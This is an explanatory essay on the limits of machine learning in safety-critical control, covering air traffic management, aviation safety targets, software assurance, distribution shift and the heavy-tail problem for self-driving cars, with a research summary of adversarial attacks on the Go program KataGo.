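# The limits of machine learning in safety-critical control, from self-driving cars to air traffic management

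## What these control tasks demand and how learned systems work

Safety-critical control is the steering of vehicles or traffic where a mistake can kill people, such as driving a car or keeping aircraft apart. Engineers now build parts of these control systems with machine learning. They fit a model to data or simulated experience, and the fitted model, rather than rules written by a programmer, determines what the system does. Software made this way is called a learned system. People disagree about whether to trust such a system in tasks where it has few examples to learn from and its errors can be fatal.

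Dangerous situations tend to be scarce in the data available to train learned systems. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the present rate of mid-air collisions for jet transport aircraft at about one in every 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly more than 75 million hours a year, so that is roughly one collision every nine years. The risk fell by a factor of nearly 100 between 1970 and 2025 while traffic grew eightfold. As a result, developers have almost no recent collisions from which a system could learn. Road crashes are far more common, but particular situations on the road can still be rare. A mattress sliding off a lorry, or a police officer waving cars through a red light, may appear only a few times in a very large body of driving data. Engineers call these edge cases. A plainer term is rare situations, meaning those that seldom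 appear in training or test data but that the system must still handle safely.

### Three layers of air traffic management

Air traffic management works in three layers, and the time for a decision shrinks from days to seconds between the outermost and the last.

Flow management works furthest ahead, from days to minutes before the traffic arrives. Planners adjust routes and departure times so that no stretch of airspace receives more aircraft than its controllers can handle. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that manages the European network, reports in its *European Aviation Overview* (2026) that the network carried 11.1 million flights in 2025 and that flow measures delayed them by an average of 2.4 minutes each, or about 27 million minutes in total. Limits en route accounted for 1.7 minutes of the average and limits at airports for 0.7. A poor plan can add delay or send too many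 aircraft to one controller, but it does not by itself bring two aircraft too close together, because controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Katz and colleagues use a broader category, strategic separation, which also includes the design of the airspace, such as the rule that eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones.

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart in flight. The minimum separation taught to trainees at NATS, the British air traffic control company, is 5 nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Two airliners approaching head-on at 450 knots each close 15 nautical miles a minute, so they would cover the 5 miles in 20 seconds. A controller therefore has to resolve a conflict minutes before it would happen.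 NATS training goes beyond this minimum by teaching controllers to give instructions that would keep the aircraft apart even if no further instruction followed, for instance by stopping a climb 1,000 feet below crossing traffic. Controllers still make these decisions themselves, using software that points out possible conflicts but does not propose how to resolve them.

If separation fails, equipment on board has about a minute to prevent a collision. The current system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and calculates how soon and how closely they will pass. Below certain thresholds it alerts the crew to the traffic, and if the danger grows it issues an instruction such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". TCAS picks whichever of a climb or a descent gives the larger vertical gap, then selects the mildest manoeuvre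 in that direction that still gives the required distance. Each projection assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to respond. In earlier modelling cited by Katz and colleagues, TCAS cut the risk of collision about eightfold when one of the two aircraft carried it. TCAS has no learned part. It consists of hand-written if-then rules, which its designers have found hard to change because a small adjustment can alter the collision risk and the number of false alarms in ways that are difficult to foresee.

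A car on a public road has no comparable layers around it. Nobody plans traffic to keep two cars from meeting at a junction, and no controller watches them approach. The driver, or the system that replaces the driver, must perceive, predict and act alone, and at 100 kilometres per hour the car travels 28 metres every second. But a car can usually stop, which gives it what engineers call a safe fallback state, a condition the system can enter when it cannot continue safely. An airliner in cruise has to keep flying, and a controller cannot halt the aircraft in a sector while someone investigates a fault.

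### How engineers make and test a learned system

In supervised learning, developers start from examples that pair an input with the right answer: a camera image with a note of where the pedestrians are, or a radar picture with the instruction that a good controller gave. They choose a type of function $f_\theta$ whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers $\theta$. In a neural network these numbers are the weights, and there may be thousands or many millions of them. Training means searching for the weights that make the average error over the $n$ examples small:

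$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the right answer and $\ell$ measures how bad a mistake is. The fitted function also produces answers for inputs that were not among the examples.

A function with enough weights can reproduce its training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones, so developers score the finished system on a held-out test set of examples that they never used in training. The NATS course tests human trainees in a similar way. Trainees practise on about 30 simulator exercises of increasing difficulty, then take an examination on exercises they have not seen. Carvell and colleagues put software through an adapted version of the course and also keep the examination exercises hidden from it. All the trainees' simulator exercises take place in one invented sector of airspace, so a good result is evidence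 about that sector and similar traffic, and trainees must pass further stages before receiving a licence.

The test score carries over to real use only if the cases there come from the same source as the cases in the data. Let $P$ be the distribution of situations in training and testing, meaning how often each sort of situation occurs, and let $Q$ be the distribution in use. The held-out score estimates the average error under $P$. If $Q$ differs from $P$, which is called a distribution shift, the score no longer estimates the average error in use. Examples include snow in a city whose data came from dry months, and a new aircraft type or a redrawn sector boundary for an air traffic tool.

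A test can miss failures in rare situations even when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. Suppose that one case in 100,000 contains an obstacle that the system always misjudges. A test set of 10,000 cases has roughly a one-in-ten chance of including at least one such case, and the fault lowers average accuracy by only a thousandth of a percentage point. It adds just as little to the average error that training reduces, so training does little to correct it. Developers can weight such cases more heavily, or collect or simulate more of them, but someone has to think of the situation first.

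Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it the correct answers. The system acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward, for example a large penalty when two aircraft lose separation and a small one for each minute of delay. Over many simulated runs, the training procedure adjusts the system's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, to raise the total reward. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, comes from a related method, dynamic programming. Its designers computed the alerting policy that best balances safety against nuisance alerts under a probabilistic model of encounters. A simulator can produce thousands of near-collisions, which are rare in real data and too dangerous to stage in flight. But the distribution $P$ then comes from the simulator, so the system never encounters behaviour that the simulator's builders left out. In *Finding Common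 Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report that guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concentrates on supervised learning from stored data and treats reinforcement learning as more complex and not yet fully covered.

The usual protection against distribution shift is to specify in advance the conditions in which a system may operate, including place, weather, traffic and equipment. These conditions form its operating domain (formally, the operational design domain). A robotaxi might be approved for certain streets without snow, and a cockpit advisory tool for one aircraft type between certain altitudes. The developer must show that the data cover that domain, and the operator must keep the system inside it. This works well for conditions that someone can name and a sensor can detect, but poorly for unexpected events such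 as a mattress falling onto an approved motorway on a clear day.

A system can also change after approval. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published by the US civil aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. A manufacturer may retrain a fixed system on data from service, but each new version has to pass the safety checks again. Nobody can check each version of a system that adapts in flight, so the checks would have to address the learning process itself, which the FAA treats as a matter for research. The conditions around a fixed system can still change, and the FAA expects the developer to consider from the start the range of conditions the product will meet over its whole life.

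### Safety targets in aviation

A safety target is the highest rate a regulator accepts for a given kind of failure or accident. The best known, one in a billion per flight hour, comes from the rules for equipment on large aeroplanes, though people often quote it as if it governed all of aviation. *AC 25.1309-1B*, an FAA advisory circular on how manufacturers can show that aircraft systems are safe, sorts failure conditions by the harm they would do and sets an allowable range of probability for each class. A failure condition is a state of the aeroplane caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all flight displays.

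| Severity class | Typical effect | Term for the allowed probability | Upper limit per flight hour, "on the order of" | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | None | E |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins | Probable | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ | B |
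| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ | A |

For the catastrophic class, the exact wording is an average probability per flight hour "on the order of 1 × 10⁻⁹ or less". This average is the number of times the condition is likely to occur during the working life of all aeroplanes of the type, divided by the total hours they will fly. The world's jet fleet takes about 13 years to fly a billion hours, which suggests why nobody shows compliance by flying aeroplanes and counting how often the condition occurs.

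According to an FAA appendix, the figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour dates from the 1960s, when the British civil aviation authority was writing the rules for Concorde. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ for all such faults together. It then assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. The figure therefore applies to a single failure condition and rests on round assumptions. The FAA has kept it because the aeroplanes built under it have proved acceptably safe, but warns that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

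Two further conditions matter for learned systems. First, no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however improbable, so a designer could not rely on one learned component for the aeroplane's safety just because its test scores were excellent. Second, the FAA applies the numbers only to hazards that are "statistically controllable", such as parts that wear out or break at a measurable rate. A programming mistake doesn't qualify, because it is present in every copy from the first day and causes harm whenever the triggering situation arises.

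Ground systems come under different rules. EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001) sets requirements for organisations that provide air traffic services, covering people and procedures as well as equipment. *Quantitative Safety Levels* gives the overall target, which is that air traffic management should directly contribute to no more than 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour. This target covers the whole service, including procedures and controllers' errors, whereas the aircraft figure limits one failure condition. For collisions en route, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations' aviation agency, has used a separate target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for the loss of vertical, sideways or lengthwise spacing. The collision rate that Katz and colleagues report works out at about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, roughly a tenth of the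 European target. The comparison is loose because the European target also covers accidents other than mid-air collisions and applies to one region.

American practice on the ground depends more on judgement. Under the FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2026), the safety manual of the branch that runs air traffic control, the staff who propose a change describe the system and identify hazards. If there may be a hazard, a panel of experts analyses and assesses the risk and decides how to treat it, reaching its findings by consensus. Applying "one in a billion" to a learned tool for controllers therefore means borrowing a figure from the certification of aircraft equipment. The tool would have to fit within a budget, or satisfy a panel, that also takes account of the people who use it.

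### Why ordinary software assurance fits learned systems badly

Because program errors have no failure rate, regulators control them through development assurance, which is planned and systematic work throughout a project to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. Engineers can test a simple device in every state, but the FAA accepts that testing a complex system this way may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. Development assurance takes the place of exhaustive testing for these systems. Assurance in general means the evidence and argument that a system meets its safety requirements. The amount a developer must supply depends on the assurance level in the table above, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety.

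The method depends on traceability. Engineers write requirements for the aircraft, derive from them requirements for each system and then for each piece of software, and justify each step by argument. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, a reviewer can trace any line of code back to a written requirement, and any requirement forward to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. This makes it easy to spot unrequired code and unmet requirements. The rules of TCAS suit this kind of review. If a requirement specifies an alert when the time to closest approach falls below a threshold, a reviewer can find the comparison in the program and test it on either side of the threshold.

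In a learned system, a developer can trace a requirement such as "detect every aircraft on the runway" to a neural network as a whole, but no further. According to the FAA's roadmap, the level below consists only of weights performing basic arithmetic, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement or explain why it has its value. This is because developers use machine learning largely for tasks they cannot specify, such as recognizing which patterns of pixels amount to an aircraft, and the training data take the place of the missing specification. A gap in the data is then a gap in the requirements, but no blank entry in a table shows it to a reviewer.

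Other standard checks are less effective for neural networks, for related reasons. Testers of ordinary software measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise, because an unexercised branch may contain an error. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage and reveal almost nothing. Engineers also examine how each part of a system could fail and with what result. The FAA doubts that they can do this for a network whose abnormal behaviour they may be unable to identify in advance. Another hazard is that converting a network trained on powerful computers to run on small on-board processors can slightly alter its outputs.

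A reviewer cannot know, without testing, what a neural network does with inputs that its training data barely covered. This is a bigger problem than randomness, which people often name. A network with fixed weights is a fixed function, and Bezzecchi and colleagues insist that its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable in that sense, because similar inputs normally produce similar outputs.

Even so, the FAA has not ruled out learned systems. It expects its existing regulations to work for fixed learned systems. Those regulations require equipment to perform its intended function and designers to reduce the effects of failure to an acceptable level. But the FAA finds the detailed guidance for software and complex hardware inadequate, and it suggests extensive stress testing of the component, followed by tests of the surrounding system and the aircraft. EASA is developing learning assurance,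 a set of checks on data, training and models that supplements the ordinary process. Traceability requirements are looser for ground systems. Under EUROCONTROL's 2001 requirement, safety requirements must be traceable to the functions they serve, and evidence can include professional judgement as well as statistics. A learned tool as a whole could perhaps meet that standard even if its weights remained hard to interpret, but it is unclear how much the evidence would be worth.

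People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some hold that the limit is inherent, because a system that generalises from examples will fail where the examples run out, and more data only moves that point. Others think measured safety should decide, so a learned system with a better accident record than people should do the work even if nobody can trace how its weights produce its decisions. Many aviation engineers accept learned parts if designers confine them to bounded functions and let conventional software or a person overrule them. The disagreement depends on five questions: whether testing can show that a learned system is safe enough, whether the record of self-driving cars shows that such systems cope with rare situations, how far automation has come in air traffic control and by what means, whether proofs and backup systems can guarantee safety, and whether a human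 supervisor can catch the machine's mistakes in time.

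## The case that learned systems cannot be relied on in rare situations

The view that the limit is inherent has two prominent defenders. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs the autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that learned systems lack a kind of reasoning that people use when they have too little information. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that the world holds too many different surprises for developers to train systems to handle them one at a time. Both arguments draw on the general statistical claim that a model fitted to examples is not guaranteed to work on cases unlike them.

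### Reasoning when information is missing

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, distinguishes bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from sensory information, from top-down reasoning, which fills the gaps using experience and expectation. A driver on a snowy road uses both when she sees fragments of the lane markings and infers where the rest are.

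Cummings ranks driving tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Keeping between two clear lines takes skill. Stopping at a stop sign means choosing the right rule. When leaves cover half the sign, the driver needs knowledge to work out what it is, and a junction with several contradictory signs calls for expertise, because no rule settles what to do. Cummings expects learned systems to perform well at the level of skill, provided the sensors work, and to fail at the higher levels, because they detect patterns without understanding causes. The usual remedy is to collect more examples of whatever went wrong. She calls this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" and doubts that anyone can do enough of it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long made a similar argument. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, he points out that there is little data on uncommon situations,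 and that people get through them by common sense.

Her position has changed little as the technology has advanced. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* she wrote that "probabilistic estimates do not approximate judgment under uncertainty", and that the models cannot assess whether their own estimates are good enough to act on. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) she extended the criticism to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, arguing that neural networks are "nondeterministic by design". That is true of chatbots, which usually pick among likely next words partly at random, but not of an image classifier with fixed weights, which gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. Her worry about unpredictability still applies to the classifier in another form, because a slightly different image, such as one with the sun at another angle, may produce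 a different answer.

The 2021 argument is about machine learning "in current formulations", so better systems could overturn it. A large enough collection of pictures might also include cases like a half-covered stop sign. Developers now build driving models intended to reason about unfamiliar scenes, the ability she found missing. Whether such a model really reasons from the top down is debatable, but for safety it matters more whether it gets new situations right, which we cannot determine from the ladder alone.

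### The interpolation argument

A more general argument makes no assumptions about how people think. It has four steps:

1. Developers fit a model to a sample of situations.
2. Statistical theory limits the model's error only for situations that come from the same source as the sample.
3. The sample contains few rare situations, or none.
4. So nothing limits the model's error in rare situations.

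A model's design and training environment shape its behavior, along with the sample developers fit it to. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same filters at every position, which helps it recognize a pedestrian at the edge of the frame after training on pedestrians in the middle. Developers who train models in a simulator also build some physics into it.

The claim about statistical theory is nearly right. If a developer tests a system on 10,000 independent held-out cases, the measured error rate will, with 95 percent confidence, be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate for that source of cases. The theory even gives a limit for a rare situation that belongs to the same source. Let $e_P$ be the overall error rate, $\varepsilon$ the share of cases that are of the rare sort, and $e_R$ the error rate on those. Then

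$$e_P = \varepsilon\, e_R + (1-\varepsilon)\, e_{\text{rest}} \ \ge\ \varepsilon\, e_R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_R \le \frac{e_P}{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the system errs in 1 percent of all cases and the rare sort makes up one case in 100,000. The formula then gives an upper limit of 1,000 on $e_R$, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. The limit becomes informative only if the overall error rate falls below one in 100,000. For situations that never occur in the original source, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the formula gives no limit.

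Developers can make up for scarce road data by staging or simulating rare situations, but Koopman (2018) objects in *Software Risk and Autonomy* that these methods cover only what somebody has thought of. He later defined an edge case, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world. His team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

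Assumptions about the task can limit the error where data cannot, so the conclusion that nothing limits it is too strong. An engineer who knows that braking distance grows with the square of speed can measure it at 50 and 80 kilometres per hour and predict it fairly well at 120. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that for a certain class of functions of very many variables, the error outside the sampled region shrinks steadily as the approximation gets finer, though perhaps more slowly than the error inside it. But the method requires the user to know in advance how strongly the function depends on each variable, and engineers do not know this for the function that turns a camera image into the label "pedestrian".

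The four steps show that a good test score is no evidence of safety in rare situations. The system may still perform well there, even where no limit exists.

### Whether new inputs lie outside the data

People often argue in geometric terms that learned systems can interpolate between their examples but cannot extrapolate beyond them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that the usual definition of these words cannot mark the limit of what learned systems do.

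The definition uses the convex hull of the data, which for points on a sheet of paper is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new input counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and as extrapolation if it falls outside. An image is a point in a space with one dimension for each number that describes it, so even a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for $N$ points scattered evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull goes to 1 if $N$ is greater than $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. At 100 dimensions this threshold is already about 11 trillion examples.

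Real images behave in much the same way. The researchers checked whether test images from three standard collections fell inside the hull of the training images. As they used more of the dimensions, the share that did dropped exponentially towards zero. They repeated the check on the internal representation that a trained network computes, where the data might be more neatly arranged. With 10 of its 512 dimensions, 90 percent of the test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell inside the hull. With 20 dimensions the share was 26 percent, and with 30 it was 1 percent. Yet networks classify such test images well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when training and test cases come from the same source.

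So a model can be right about inputs outside the hull and wrong about inputs inside it. Koopman illustrates the second case by imagining training data that form two clusters, one from dry roads and one from wet roads. A damp road after the rain has stopped lies between them, well inside the hull, but the system has no examples of it and may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet.

This reply does not refute the argument, because none of the four steps involves a hull. An ordinary test photograph lies outside the hull of the training photographs but is still typical of their source. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited", meaning that test images fall outside the hull but not arbitrarily far outside. The reply does remove the suggestion that learned systems must break down beyond the edge of the data, but the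 data still give no assurance about situations they represent poorly.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Experiments can show how much this lack of assurance matters in practice. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied "underspecified" training processes, meaning those that can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data.

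One of their simpler examples is an epidemic. In its early days, the number of infections grows at a rate that depends on how easily the disease spreads and how long people stay infectious. Many pairs of these two values give the same growth rate and so fit the early data equally well, but they can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The fitting procedure returns one of these pairs, depending on its arbitrary starting point.

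The same thing happens in neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They also took a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection and finished its training 30 times with different random choices. They tested all the copies on ordinary held-out images, digitally degraded versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

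| Test images | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies performed almost identically on ordinary images. The spread between copies of the smaller network was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images, and a copy's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on pixelated ones. Similarly, ten copies of a system for detecting eye disease performed alike on images from the types of camera used in training but diverged on images from a new type. A developer who replaces a camera on an approved vehicle could run into the same problem, and nobody could tell from the original test report.

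These networks are old, and their accuracies are a poor guide to how a vision system of 2026 would score, but comparing them still helps show the effect of size. The larger network lost 31 percentage points on pixelated images, compared with 56 for the smaller one, so more data and a bigger model had reduced the loss considerably by 2020. The spread between copies shrank less consistently, and for altered contrast it more than doubled, even though all copies of the larger network shared most of their training.

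Developers hope that much larger models trained on varied data will generalize to unfamiliar settings. In USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don't Know What They Don't Know*, the engineer Rahul Jain treats this as an open question for vehicles, since developers have so far trained each type on its own data rather than combining data from, say, pavement robots and cars. Recent evidence from products on sale is mixed at best. Cummings told Physics Today that her team had repeatedly driven several recent car models at an inflatable dummy at 40 miles per hour, and that one driver-assistance system could not reliably detect it. Pedestrians are common, so her result shows that one product is poor, but not how well the best systems handle new situations.

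### The heavy tail of surprises

Koopman imagines 1,000 kinds of surprise on the road, each of which a car meets once per 100 million miles on average. The car would then meet a surprise of some kind about every 100,000 miles. A company that drives a million test miles would meet about ten. If it permanently fixed all ten kinds, it would remove 1 percent of the total, and the average distance between surprises would rise from 100,000 miles to about 101,000.

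More driving helps, and a short formula shows how much. Let $\lambda_i$ be the rate per mile of surprise $i$. If surprises arrive independently and the company fixes every kind it meets, the expected rate that remains after $M$ miles is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, e^{-\lambda_i M}.$$

In this example 37 percent of the original rate remains after 100 million miles, and less than a hundredth of a percent after a billion. A large fleet could therefore find and fix most of the problems in this tail. Koopman's 2018 slides show that testing helps much less when the same rate of surprises is spread over many more kinds. He compares two cases, each with one unsafe surprise per million miles at the start and a billion miles of testing. With 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the testers meet every kind about ten times and can hope to fix them all. With 100,000 kinds, each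 occurring once per 100 billion miles, they meet only 1 percent of the kinds, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles.

The result also changes if some kinds are much more common than others. If the total stays at one surprise per 100,000 miles but ten of the 1,000 kinds account for 90 percent of it, each of those ten turns up about once in 1.1 million miles. A company would probably find nearly all of them within 5 million miles. Fixing all ten would cut the rate tenfold, to one surprise per million miles. Progress would then almost stop, because each of the other 990 kinds turns up only about once in a billion miles. The company's record would improve quickly and then level off, and the company could not tell from the early figures at what rate that would happen.

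A fix may also work for more than the case that prompted it. Suppose the original 1,000 equally common kinds fall into ten families of 100, and a fix for one member works for the whole family. The first ten surprises would come from six or seven families on average, and fixing those would remove about 65 percent of the risk instead of 1 percent. After thirty surprises, or 3 million miles, only about 4 percent would remain.

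The formula cannot show which of these cases is the real one, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in 2018. He expects a heavy tail mainly because ordinary things combine. At a stop sign on a fixed pole with a pedestrian leaning on it, a car should stop and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the sign on a pole, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. Each element is common, but 100 ordinary elements can form 161,700 different groups of three. He also doubts that fixes always work, citing reports that a school district's attempt to help train robotaxis to stop for school buses had failed. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, adds that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience, whereas the formula assumes that what is fixed stays fixed.

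*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a stronger conclusion, that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails at all. A commenter objected that real tails come to an end, because an insurer would face a finite loss even if every building it insured burned down. The objection partly applies to driving, where the harm from a single crash is limited. But Koopman's tail consists of many kinds of event rather than ever larger ones, and limiting the harm from each does not reduce how often they occur in total.

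### Whether one fix covers its neighbours

The board game Go offers a clean test of how far a fix for one failure carries over to others. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. The adversaries could query KataGo's network for its responses but had no access to its weights.

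The first adversary induced KataGo to pass too early, which let the adversary end the game while it was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a danger that KataGo misjudged. The new adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, after training with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It loses to amateurs, but human experts can learn its method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

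KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original attack stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the improved versions. They also built their own defence by training KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The table shows the results, along with how many positions KataGo examined before each move, since examining more positions makes it stronger.

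| Version of KataGo | Positions examined | Attack | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 million | Original ring attack | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | Retrained ring attack | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | New attack without a ring | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on further attacks | 65,536 | Larger ring | 56% |
| After nine rounds of mutual training | 512 | New form of ring attack | 81% |
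| After nine rounds of mutual training | 65,536 | Adversary from the last round | 42% |

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different design, and ring attacks beat that version too.

After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained on, and new attacks became less effective when it searched deeply. But the defences did not carry over well to close variants of those attacks. A person who understands one ring attack can defend against all of them about equally easily, whereas KataGo had to learn them almost separately. In the heavy-tail model, surprises that a person would group into one family may form many families for the network, so a developer who relies on human intuition will overestimate how much a fix covers.

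The win rates do not transfer to roads or airspace. An adversary searches for the one weakness that loses the game, whereas nobody chooses a hazard like a mattress on a motorway to exploit a weakness, and a weakness that nobody exploits may rarely cause trouble. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against its own style has little reason to explore odd positions. The tests stop at the network of May 2024, so they cannot show whether later versions have fixed the weakness. They do show that very high average performance does not guarantee reliability in unusual positions.

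### Recognizing a surprise

A car can meet a surprise without crashing. Koopman's slides use a round figure of one critical mishap per 100 million miles. A car that meets a surprise every 100,000 miles could match that rate if only one surprise in a thousand caused serious harm, even if its developers never fixed any type of surprise. Koopman therefore asks, in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), for vehicles that can detect when they face something new and stay safe while uncertain.

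Koopman describes seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowing down because something seemed off. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin to see. He had never trained for this, and he didn't need to identify the leash to slow down. He grants that human drivers have edge cases too, but thinks that machine learning "has no common sense" and tends to be over-confident in these situations. He therefore considers remote human assistants essential to current robotaxis.

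Underspecification offers a partial remedy, because copies of a network that agree on familiar images often disagree on unfamiliar ones. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of the smaller network disagreed on 25 percent of ordinary images and 51 percent of ObjectNet images, although both sets contained the same types of object. For the larger network, the figures were 9 and 25 percent. A developer can run several copies side by side and treat disagreement as a warning, which researchers have found to be an effective way to detect unfamiliar inputs. This method works only if the copies fail differently. The ring attack that Wang and colleagues developed against KataGo also beat other superhuman Go programs without the attack being retrained, so several of those programs run together could have agreed on the losing move.

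## The case for judging learned systems by their measured safety

People who judge learned systems by their measured safety can accept much of what Cummings and Koopman argue about rare situations. A driving system may handle a mattress on the motorway badly and still hurt fewer people than human drivers do, because it never gets drunk or tired, and drunk and tired drivers cause many crashes. On this view, such a system should replace human drivers even if no one has explained how it works.

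Medical researchers sometimes end a trial early because the treatment works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be wrong. In late 2025, a neurosurgeon argued in the New York Times that the evidence for driverless cars was now that strong. The article, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, put American road deaths in the previous year at more than 39,000. Doctors have also long used treatments without a good account of how they work, as surgeons did for generations with general anaesthetics. Examiners likewise license drivers after watching them drive, without knowing what happens in their brains.

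Schneier sets this against a passage by a co-author of *Driving Intelligence*, who finds it odd that tests of self-driving cars continue after deaths that would have halted a drug trial. One of Schneier's readers replied that researchers stop a trial when treated patients do worse than the control group, not whenever somebody dies. The reader is right about trials, since patients die even in trials of good cancer drugs. But patients agree to take part, unlike a pedestrian who crosses in front of a test car. A pill also stays the same after approval, while developers keep changing a car's software.

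### The comparative yardstick

Safety engineers say a self-driving car has a positive risk balance if it is safer than a comparable car with a human driver. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace the idea to Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which said in 2017 that regulators should license such systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping and the European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving also use human performance as their baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025).

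The calculation adds up the risk from every scenario in the operating domain. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies three quantities for each scenario $s$: how often it occurs per mile ($E_s$), the probability that it ends in a crash ($p_s$) and the average harm from such a crash ($h_s$). The total is

$$R = \sum_s E_s\, p_s\, h_s,$$

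and the balance is positive if $R$ is lower for the system than for human drivers in the same domain. A rare situation has a small $E_s$, so it adds little unless it is likely to end badly. Suppose that Koopman's surprises cause one death per 100 million miles. Koopman and Widen put the American rate for human drivers at about one death per 74 million miles, so surprises alone would use up roughly three quarters of the human rate. The car could still come out ahead, but only if everything else it did caused less than one death per 285 million miles.

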